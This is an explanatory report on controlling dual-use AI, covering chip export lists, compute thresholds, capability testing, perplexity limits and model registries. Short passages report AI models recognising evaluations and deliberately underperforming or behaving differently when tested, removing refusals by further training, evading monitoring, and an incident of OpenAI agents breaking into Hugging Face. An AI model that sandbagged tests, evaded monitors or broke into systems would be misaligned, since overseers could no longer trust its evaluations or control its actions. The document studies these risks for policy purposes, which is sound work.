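# Controlling access to dual-use AI: classifying critical components, registration and restricted access

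## Dual-use AI and the idea of a point of control

Artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology, meaning the same system can serve legitimate and harmful ends, or civilian and military ones. A model that helps a biologist plan an experiment or a programmer repair code can also help someone who wants to do damage. Some policies try to limit misuse by controlling the few things powerful AI depends on: specialised chips, training data, research results, the files that hold a finished model, and the online services through which most people reach one. The United States has applied this approach to AI since October 2022, when it first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The approach grew out of older controls on nuclear material, chemicals, pathogens and encryption.

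*Double-edged tech*, a brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), compares a narrow and a broad sense of "dual use". Export-control law mostly follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries, under which a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military uses. An American rule on pathogen research defines the term much more broadly, as covering any work that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. AI policy has not settled on either sense. The 2023 American executive order on AI, since rescinded, used "dual-use" for general-purpose models that might help with bioweapons or hacking, while the European Union's AI Act does not apply the term to models.

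Suppose a program reads the code of a widely used web server and finds a mistake that lets a malformed request extract protected data. It reports where the mistake is and which request triggers it. The server's maintainers need this information to write a repair, but an attacker can use it to break into any server that doesn't yet have the repair. The search is the same whichever use follows. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gives this example along with a physical one, the small technical gap between a drone that delivers parcels and a drone that delivers explosives.

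A ban on programs that find software flaws would mostly take them away from the defenders who obeyed it. The alternative is to decide which uses to allow based on who is using the program, on what scale, and when, rather than on what the program does. Computer security already makes distinctions based on timing, since researchers who find a flaw customarily tell the software's maker before they publish it. But applying any of these distinctions requires a point at which someone can control access or use.

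### Points of control in 2018

A point of control is a place in the making or use of a technology where someone can observe, permit or stop what happens. Brundage and colleagues used the phrase to organise a survey of possible defences, asking who could intervene in digital, physical and political security. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and appeared a year later, when its 26 authors knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI.

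In digital security, the possible points of control ranged from ordinary users, who can learn to recognise a fraudulent email, to large central services. Google's spam filter protects everyone with an account, and a cloud company can forbid malicious use of its machines, provided it can recognise such use. But relying on a central service means that a successful attack on it does more harm.

Physical security offered more points of control, from manufacturers and shops to software suppliers and users. One manufacturer, DJI, held about 70% of the consumer drone market, so a rule that bound a handful of firms could have made most new drones harder to tamper with. For shops, the paper compared limits on potentially lethal drones to limits on guns. Free software for vision and navigation was widely available, but large trained systems ran in the data centres of big companies, which could refuse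 access to them. Many countries already required drone users to register, and Americans registered more than 670,000 drones with the Federal Aviation Administration in 2016 and 2017.

One of the report's invented scenarios suggests what a register of users might add. A cleaning robot with a bomb inside kills a finance minister. The manufacturer helps investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, but they can trace it no further because the buyer paid cash. Since an assassin would not give a name voluntarily, a register would have helped only if the shop had been required to check it.

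For political security, Brundage and colleagues looked mainly to media platforms, which can ask for proof of identity or limit how fast an account posts. While they were writing, in late 2017, face-swapped pornographic videos began to spread on Reddit. After substantial media coverage, Reddit and other sites cracked down on the technique and on discussion of it. The videos did not disappear, but Brundage and colleagues thought the crackdown had probably slowed their spread, at least among less sophisticated users. Similarly, they expected determined and well-funded attackers to obtain restricted code by espionage, but hoped that AI controls in general would reduce the risk from everyone else.

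One idea they left for further research was "central access licensing", in which a provider keeps a capability in its own data centres and lets customers use it remotely, without handing over the code. The provider can then limit the speed of use, which makes bulk abuse such as automated phishing harder, and prohibit certain uses in its terms. The licence is a private contract with a company, not a government's permission. Later writers developed the idea under the name "structured access". The authors also recognised that a customer might reconstruct the underlying model from its answers, that honest researchers would lose access along with criminals, and that power would become concentrated in a few companies. Some workshop participants considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

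They also asked whether governments could monitor computing hardware somewhat as they monitor fissile material. They were warier of controls on software. AI, they noted, is like cryptography in that both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose machines and have a vast range of lawful uses. Because export controls on cryptography had gone badly, they advised against following that path, or at least urged great caution.

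### From chips to users

The 2018 survey covered robots and social media as well as AI itself. The chain for a present-day AI model is shorter and begins with chips. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors connected in a data centre, and the calculating capacity they supply is usually called compute. The model learns from data, such as text, images, computer code or genetic sequences. Algorithms are the instructions that set the model's structure and how it learns. Researchers often publish them as papers or source code, so research results can also be a target of control. Skilled people combine the compute, data and algorithms into a working model.

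Training is the run in which the chips apply the algorithms to the data. A language model repeatedly predicts the next word in a text, and the training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The resulting numbers are the model weights. The weights and the model's architecture together make up a working model, and anyone who has the files can copy them. Developers usually then refine the weights by training further on selected examples or human ratings, which typically costs far less than the main run.

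A developer who has trained a model can publish its weights or keep them. Publishing the weights creates an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. A developer who keeps the weights can offer a hosted model, which users reach over the internet. Between the user's request and the weights is ordinary software that manages accounts, filters requests, limits usage and keeps logs. Good and bad purposes often differ only at the last stage, when someone uses the model.

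*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) concludes that rules on the use of the most advanced models, where the purpose is visible, need support from rules on their development. It gives two reasons. First, training a leading model occupies an industrial facility, whereas a copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips, so copies are hard to find once the weights have spread. Second, harm need not grow with the amount of use, since one private session that yields the design of a dangerous pathogen could matter more than millions of ordinary conversations. The argument is strongest for weights that have been stolen or published, because a company that still holds the only copy can monitor and refuse users itself.

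### What makes a component controllable

Sastry and colleagues then asked which parts of the chain an authority could realistically govern, and named four properties that help.

*Detectability* means that outsiders can find what is being controlled. By one calculation, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the data centres housing such clusters can cover several football fields. But finding the building does not reveal what is running inside it, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

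A resource is *excludable* if someone can keep others from using it. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can disconnect it. In addition, while one customer is using a chip's capacity, another cannot. Published data and algorithms have neither feature, since copying them costs almost nothing and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

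A point of control is *quantifiable* if people can count or measure it. Chips can be counted and have published speeds, and the number of operations in a training run gives a rough measure of the resulting model, which is the basis of compute thresholds. No comparable unit exists for the skill of a research team.

*Supply chain concentration* means that few firms supply a component. As of early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

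Their scores for each component were as follows.

| Component | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (compute) | High | High | High | High |
| Training data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements. The "medium" excludability rating for a trained model averages two very different situations. The owner can exclude nearly everyone from weights on a well-guarded server, but nobody can exclude anyone from weights on a public download site. The table also has no row for the hosted service, which would probably do well on all four counts because the provider is easy to find, can close an account, can count requests, and has few rivals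 at the frontier.

A high score shows that control is feasible, but control may still miss the danger. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, gives an example from drug discovery. Researchers ran a small specialised model on an in-house server, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Rules aimed at giant data centres would not have covered this work. Guha and colleagues suggest that laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may be better places to intervene than the model when the concern is a biological weapon. Sastry and colleagues partly agree. They list small models with dangerous specialised abilities among the limits of their own approach, and would leave small-scale computing alone.

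### Classification, registration and licensing

Choosing a point of control does not settle what to do there. Governments have three basic instruments, which differ in how much they demand.

Classification sorts items into controlled and uncontrolled categories, but does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. Critical components are the items that a rule singles out because dangerous capability depends on them.

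Registration requires people or organizations to tell an authority who they are and what they have or do. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes it as a requirement to be known to a government agency to take part legally in an activity, and gives cars, medical devices and securities offerings as examples. Hadfield's proposal for advanced AI models would require disclosure to the government but no particular test result or safety standard. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a longer design study that Hadfield co-wrote, also keep licensing requirements out of the registry to limit the extra work for developers.

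A licence is permission that one must obtain before acting. The law article *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) quotes a definition under which an activity is unlawful until the applicant has proven otherwise. A developer subject to a registration rule may proceed after filing the form, whereas one subject to a licensing rule must wait for a decision and may be refused.

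Regulators use the instruments in sequence. They define which items are covered, record who has them, and restrict who may use them. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, includes all three steps. It keeps a list of regulated agents and a national database of the organisations that handle them. Those organisations must disclose who has access, and the government inspects their premises and runs background checks on key individuals. A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones, because inspectors do not look for an agent that is missing from the list.

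The boundary between registration and licensing is less firm than the definitions suggest. Under Hadfield's scheme, commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, and the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration if it discovered a serious risk. Registration on these terms begins to resemble a licence that the state grants automatically and can take back. Guha and colleagues, who assess registration and licensing separately, also find the conventional categories malleable. The important features of any particular scheme are whether an official can block a model and at what stage.

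Critics raise three main objections to controls of this kind. First, a licensing scheme could take months or years to establish and would weigh most heavily on those with the fewest resources, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, the policy brief that accompanies the article by Guha and colleagues. Second, a register gathers commercial and strategic secrets in one place, which attracts spies, and the confidentiality that protects those secrets also keeps outsiders from checking how officials use their power. Third, controls are hard to enforce because the people it is most important to stop have the strongest reasons to get round them, by theft, by smuggling or by downloading a model that is already public.

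## Deciding which components are critical

Regulators need a way to decide which chips, datasets and models count as critical components. They can describe the controlled items in a list, measure the computing used to train a model, or test what the model can do. Each method will cover some harmless things and miss some dangerous ones. The methods also differ in how easily developers can get around them and how quickly they go out of date.

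### Control lists

An entry on an export-control list has four parts: the item, the technical parameters that separate controlled versions from the rest, the reason for the control, and the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. For example, in the October 2023 version of the US Commerce Department's entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, the item is an integrated circuit that contains digital processing units. The main parameter is a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The main reason for the control is regional stability, and the destinations include China and several dozen other countries. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and a company needs a licence to ship it to China.

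An exporter can classify most chips this way from a data sheet, but manufacturers can also use the number to design chips that fall outside the rule. An earlier version of the rule, from October 2022, covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly. The Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange condition a year later.

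Lists are harder to apply to components that are not hardware. Kolja Brockmann, in an analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that algorithms, training data and models might fall under existing lists as software or as technology. Software is controlled if an entry names it, or if it is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and it is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance the entry describes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's examples of such information include blueprints, formulae and models, so a trained AI model could conceivably qualify.

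Under either heading, someone has to connect the AI component to a particular item on the list. Brockmann suggests looking for the connection at each stage of development. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it will rarely count as required, even when the finished model is subject to control. The intended use is also hard to tell from raw data, but it becomes clearer once people select, label and package the data with a goal in mind. Sonar recordings labelled by type of submarine, for instance, serve a narrower purpose than a copy of the public web. Many arms manufacturers build or commission their own datasets, which makes their models easier to classify.

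The approach works worst for general-purpose models. General language models are not specially designed for missile development, but missile engineers may still find them useful. According to SIPRI's analysis, off-the-shelf AI products can end up in sensitive military systems, but controls cannot cover all widely useful data and models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Lists also generally exempt basic scientific research and anything in the public domain, so a company that would need a licence to send a model to one foreign customer might escape the requirement by publishing the weights for everyone.

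"Catch-all" controls cover unlisted software and technology intended for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Because they are based on how an item will be used, they need no technical description and do not go out of date when the technology changes. But they work only if somebody knows the use in advance, which is often impossible with a model that thousands of customers download.

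Enforcement is difficult even when the definitions are clear. Exporters almost always send models and data as files, which don't pass through customs, so authorities have to rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters. States also disagree about how strictly to read "specially designed". Brockmann recommends that states publish their interpretations, say which military uses should trigger controls, and add entries with technical parameters for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. Technical parameters seem workable for a narrow tool with a measurable error rate, but it is much less clear which ones could define a general-purpose model.

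### Compute thresholds

The parameter that lawmakers have mostly chosen is the number of operations in a model's training. The European Union's AI Act uses a line of 10²⁵ operations and California's SB 53 a line of 10²⁶. For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

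Training a model with 10¹¹ active parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under a threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer then trains the model further with the same number of operations, the total rises to 1.8 × 10²⁵ and the model crosses the threshold. A rule therefore has to specify whether later training counts, and who must report it when a different company does that training. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the calculation includes only these active parameters, so a model's total size can grow several times over without changing the number of operations.

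The main advantage of a count of training operations is that it is available early. A developer has to plan the size of a run before starting it, so an authority can learn about a model before it exists. The count can also be converted into chips and time. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and if a training run achieves 40% of that, 25,000 chips need nearly four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The same chips reach 10²⁵ in under two weeks.

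But the formula covers only training on a fixed body of text, and developers can also improve a model in other ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, but D does not include these attempts. A rule can add the operations used for reinforcement learning to the total, but each may improve the model by a very different amount than an operation used for reading text. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress sped up at roughly the same time as reasoning models arrived and developers focused more on reinforcement learning.

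Distillation can also make a model more capable than its training count suggests. A small model that learns from a large model's answers can acquire some of its abilities, but the small model's count does not include the operations that produced the large one. Using more computation when the model is in use can have the same effect, and the training count omits that too. The model in the example above needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard problem take 2 × 10¹⁶. That is about two billionths of the operations used to train it, and it may be enough to solve a problem that the model would fail if it answered at once.

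The best evidence of how far the operation count has drifted from capability came in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

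A training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, a leading developer. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish drew this conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform, outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers' models, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

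"Most" allows for exceptions, and another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. His own estimates show how little outsiders can tell about training compute. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure he revised his guess to around 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter. The formula then gives about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a quarter of his earlier figure and below 10²⁶. A regulator applying a compute threshold will need the developer's own records, which companies usually keep secret from competitors.

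Lowering the compute cutoff brings more harmless models under the rule. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued on 30 November that a 10²⁵ cutoff could impose costs on smaller developers and so help better-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the cutoff about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations of leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because most of its 2026 models are within a factor of ten of the cutoff. The concern about smaller developers still holds, but regulators can address it by exempting companies below a certain size.

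Lowering the threshold would also help only for a limited time. Nesov estimated that the new training methods of 2026 achieve about as much as the older ones with a third of the operations. Two improvements of that size would cut the computing needed for a given ability ninefold, which nearly cancels the move from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. This worried backslashN because some proposals for international agreements assume that inspectors can find every cluster of chips large enough to matter. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need, and thought that a model as strong as Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the new methods. On that estimate, dangerous training runs still need big data centres, but the size needed shrinks each year.

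### Testing what a model can do

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities assesses potential harm more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. This increase is often called uplift. Unlike a list or a count of operations, the test separates what the model contributes from what people could already do without it.

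Measuring uplift precisely requires many participants. Suppose that 3 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 9 of 30 succeed with it. The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from nearly zero to about 40 points. A regulator could read the result as a serious warning or as noise. Larger groups would narrow the interval, but they take time to recruit, and the developer may have a newer model by the time the study ends. Developers therefore also use automated sets of questions and tasks, which are quick to run but less like a real attack.

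Results also depend on how hard the testers try. If they fail to get the model to do something, someone else might still succeed. Testers can give the model more attempts, better instructions, or tools such as a web browser and a program that runs code. They can also train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Without that step, they may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Outside testers who have only the public version and a few days can easily miss an ability that users find later, with months to experiment and techniques that did not exist at the time of the test. The problem is worst for open-weight models, since anyone can train the refusals away. A developer that faces extra duties after a bad result also has a reason to test less thoroughly.

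Test results can also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and test tasks often look artificial, with invented companies and unusually tidy files. A model that recognises a test might deliberately perform worse than it can, or behave more carefully than it would with a real customer, in which case the result is a poor guide to how it will act in use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects awareness of evaluation and training to grow as models improve (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

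Governments and companies have built policy on such tests anyway. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and many policies of this kind take effect only when a model reaches some level of capability. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. Tests have an important advantage over a compute threshold because they can detect a small model that is dangerous. But the weights already exist when testing begins, and someone could steal them before it ends.

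### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested that AI developers compare their models by how well they predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This measure falls between counting operations and testing for particular dangers.

A language model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every possible token. Its loss on that prediction is the negative natural log of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The average loss over a long text the model has not seen is its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss. If the average loss is 0.69, the perplexity is about 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, because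 likely tokens can be stored in fewer bits than unlikely ones.

Pachocki thinks that modern AI's general intelligence comes from training a good compressor, and that most other techniques are ways of harnessing it. On that view, perplexity tracks general ability however a developer achieves it, so it reflects improvements in training algorithms that a compute threshold misses. He published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

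Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he writes that he does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) covers a statement in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

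Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he raised three objections to basing a limit on it.

His first objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which happens afterwards. He supported this with Anthropic's internal capability score, which combines a model's results on hundreds of tests into one number. The score is a modified version of Epoch AI's public index, and *Epoch AI*, an unofficial reference page, cautions that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared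 with 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's own perplexity curve supports him. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the data, notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Someone watching only this measure would have concluded that little was happening at OpenAI for most of that time.

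Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Developers could, with almost no downside, change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, but concedes that a developer could easily and deliberately worsen a model's result on a known dataset. A binding limit would give developers a reason to do so.

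Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights a related concern from the same essay, that laboratories could use the time under a limit to find better training methods and then advance quickly once it lifted.

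Different companies' losses per token are also not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.0 and about 0.77. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right, since one can divide by the number of characters instead. But each company also measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two published curves can be compared, not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A common limit would need a common test text and probably an outside body to run the measurement.

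Even then, perplexity would be a poor way to decide which models are critical. It measures general ability, and nobody has shown which level corresponds to dangerous skill in biology or hacking. It makes more sense as one of several indicators. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

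### A cheap filter followed by tests

The four methods fail in different places, which is the main reason to combine them.

| Method | Harmless things it covers | Dangerous things it misses | How developers can get round it | What makes it go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | Ordinary products, if entries are broad | General-purpose models and published software | Design a product just below a parameter | New products |
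| Compute threshold | Large models without dangerous skills | Small specialised models, distilled models | Stop just below the line, or leave later training out of the count | More efficient training |
| Capability test | Few, if the test resembles a real attack | Abilities that testers did not look for or draw out | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly | New tools and techniques that improve an old model |
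| Perplexity limit | Good predictors with little later training | Gains from reinforcement learning | Make the loss look worse | A growing share of progress after pretraining |

A regulator cannot carefully test every model, but it can use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, then base any restrictions on the results. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and that a test identifies 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Testing all 1,000 would catch 8 dangerous models and flag 99 harmless ones. If a compute threshold first selected 100 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, testing only those would catch about 7 dangerous models and flag about 9 harmless ones, with a tenth of the testing effort.

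The threshold should therefore be low. If it selects a harmless model, testing can correct the mistake, but nobody will test a dangerous model that falls below it. The disagreement between Anthropic and Sacks also depends on what happens above the threshold. A 10²⁵ line is easy to defend if developers who cross it have to fill in a form and run some tests, but Sacks's objection is much stronger if they have to wait months for a licence.

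Even a low threshold will miss small specialised models like the one from drug discovery. These need a separate rule for when to test them, perhaps based on their training data (researchers have proposed sorting biological data into tiers by risk) or on their intended use, as in catch-all controls. Distilled models also need their own rule, for example that any model trained on a restricted model's answers must be tested, however few operations its own training took. A pass should expire after a set time or after substantial further training, because new tools can make an old model more capable.

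Test questions also need protection, since a developer that knows them can train its model to fail them. The American government keeps its own benchmark of cyber capability secret. Finally, a regulator could test a small random sample of the models below the threshold each year. If any turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would know the threshold was too high.

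## Registering developers and models

After deciding which models are critical, a regulator still has to find out who is building them. Registration requires developers to identify themselves, as companies already do in many other industries. Under the European Union's REACH regulation, for example, a company must register any chemical it makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. An AI register can list models, the companies that develop them, or both. The choice matters because a company with one model above a compute threshold counts as a covered developer, even if all its other models fall below it.

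### What a developer would file

McKernon and colleagues worked out a design for a national register of models in 2024. The developer files, and it must be a legal entity, so that the authorities can contact it and if necessary sue it. It has to file before the public can use the model if any of these conditions holds:

- The model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It learned from at least 10¹⁴ tokens of data.
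- It uses at least 10¹² active parameters when it runs.
- It took at least 10²³ operations to train, and either its training data came mainly from a high-risk area or someone has shown that it makes harm in such an area easier. The areas are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, hacking, and AI that copies or improves itself.

The first three numbers exclude every model released before 2024. Using several measures catches some models that a compute threshold alone would miss. For example, by the formula C = 6ND, training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 10¹⁴ tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This is about a quarter of the compute threshold, but the developer would still have to register the model because of the amount of training data.

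The fourth condition now looks the most important. The first would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but under the fourth, a model that demonstrably helps with cyberattacks qualifies with only a thousandth as many operations. However, someone has to demonstrate that ability, which brings back all the problems of capability tests.

The proposal sets the deadline at public release because earlier filings would be less reliable and would cover many experimental models never used outside the company. By contrast, American pesticide makers register a product before they manufacture it, and drug companies register a new drug before clinical trials. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release and would like governments to eventually see models during development. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good argument for such early access. Roll Call's *AI companies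 would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that one of the OpenAI models involved was still unreleased, so a register with this deadline might have had no entry for it.

Requiring a separate filing for every version would overwhelm developers and regulators, since GPT-3 began as eight models and grew to at least fifty. Under the proposal, developers can group versions into a family and file a full entry only for the most capable. A new version needs its own full entry if it exceeds the previous best by 20% in size, data or computing. Otherwise, the developer only reports its name. This leaves a loophole, because after five successive increases of 15%, a version would use about twice as much computing as the original (1.15⁵ ≈ 2) without triggering a full entry. Measuring the increase from the last full entry would close this loophole. Developers would also have to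 check their entries twice a year, which should reveal such gradual growth.

A full entry covers the developer's identity and emergency contacts, the model's size and general architecture, the computing and hardware used to train it, and the amount, type and origin of its training data. It also states whether the weights are public and, if not, how the developer protects them. The developer describes any safety tests it ran, including successful attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, but doesn't have to run any particular test.

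Only approved officials could read most of the register, and the public could check only whether a given model is registered. McKernon and colleagues want civil servants rather than contractors to run the register, so that governments build their own expertise. They cite the reliance on credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft as examples of what can go wrong with outsourcing.

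### Making customers check

Developers have reasons not to register, since filing takes time and may attract further regulation. Under the proposal, those who don't register would face a fine of either a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed amount for each day of delay. A percentage adjusts the fine to the size of the company. For example, the €1.2 billion that European regulators fined Meta in 2023 for breaking data-transfer rules was about 2% of its turnover.

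The main sanction, however, would fall on customers. Any business using a covered model would have to verify that the developer had registered it, and would face fines if it didn't. An unregistered developer would then lose most of its commercial market, even if the government never fined it. American pharmacies must similarly check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner.

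Each registered model would have a unique identifier and a digital certificate, and a buyer could check either one against the public database. The duty could start 6 to 12 months after the register opens, to give businesses time to learn about it. It is aimed at companies that build models into phones, search engines and other software. McKernon and colleagues think prosecuting individual users would be a poor use of public money.

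Sanctions on customers could also affect developers abroad. A government may be unable to collect a fine from a foreign laboratory that publishes a model's weights, but it can fine the domestic companies that build products on that model.

This rule would be harder to apply than the pharmacy rule, though. A customer who finds no entry for a model can't tell whether the developer broke the law or never had to file. The filing requirement often depends on training compute, which the customer usually can't see. Under the proposal, developers are expected to guarantee to large customers that a model is either registered or exempt. It would be simpler to let developers register exemptions too, so that a missing entry always means "do not use". Modified copies of open-weight models would still be a problem, because a company may have downloaded a version that an unknown person trained further and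 renamed. The register also won't stop criminals who run a model on their own machines, because they will not consult it.

### Registering or licensing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, proposed registration as one part of a larger system. Registration and reporting would let regulators see what developers are doing, and safety standards would apply to the most capable models. These standards included a risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and continued monitoring after release. To make developers comply, the paper considered both giving a supervisory authority powers of enforcement and requiring licences, which are common in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing.

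They argue for acting before release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards are hard to make reliable once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly to people who have no safeguards. McKernon and colleagues do not dispute such dangers, but argue that licensing is premature. Officials need a standard for granting or refusing a licence, and McKernon and colleagues considered tests, security standards and incident reporting for AI too immature in 2024 to provide one. They would collect information first and decide about licensing separately.

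The disagreement is partly about whether mistakes can be reversed. If officials discover a danger a week after release, a company can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall published weights. A register that officials read after release may therefore be adequate for many hosted models, but it does little about dangerous open-weight models, where only a check before publication would help.

### Rules that governments have adopted

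Several governments have adopted filing or disclosure rules, though not all of these rules create a register. New York City began one of the earliest registers in 2019, but it covers only software that city agencies use. The main rules for private developers are as follows.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must provide | Sanction | Register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | Developing, or planning to develop, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if it learns mainly from biological sequences | Confidential reports on training plans, security, ownership of the weights and safety tests | None in the order itself | Reporting duty close to a register |
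| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Notification to the European Commission within two weeks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, of models |
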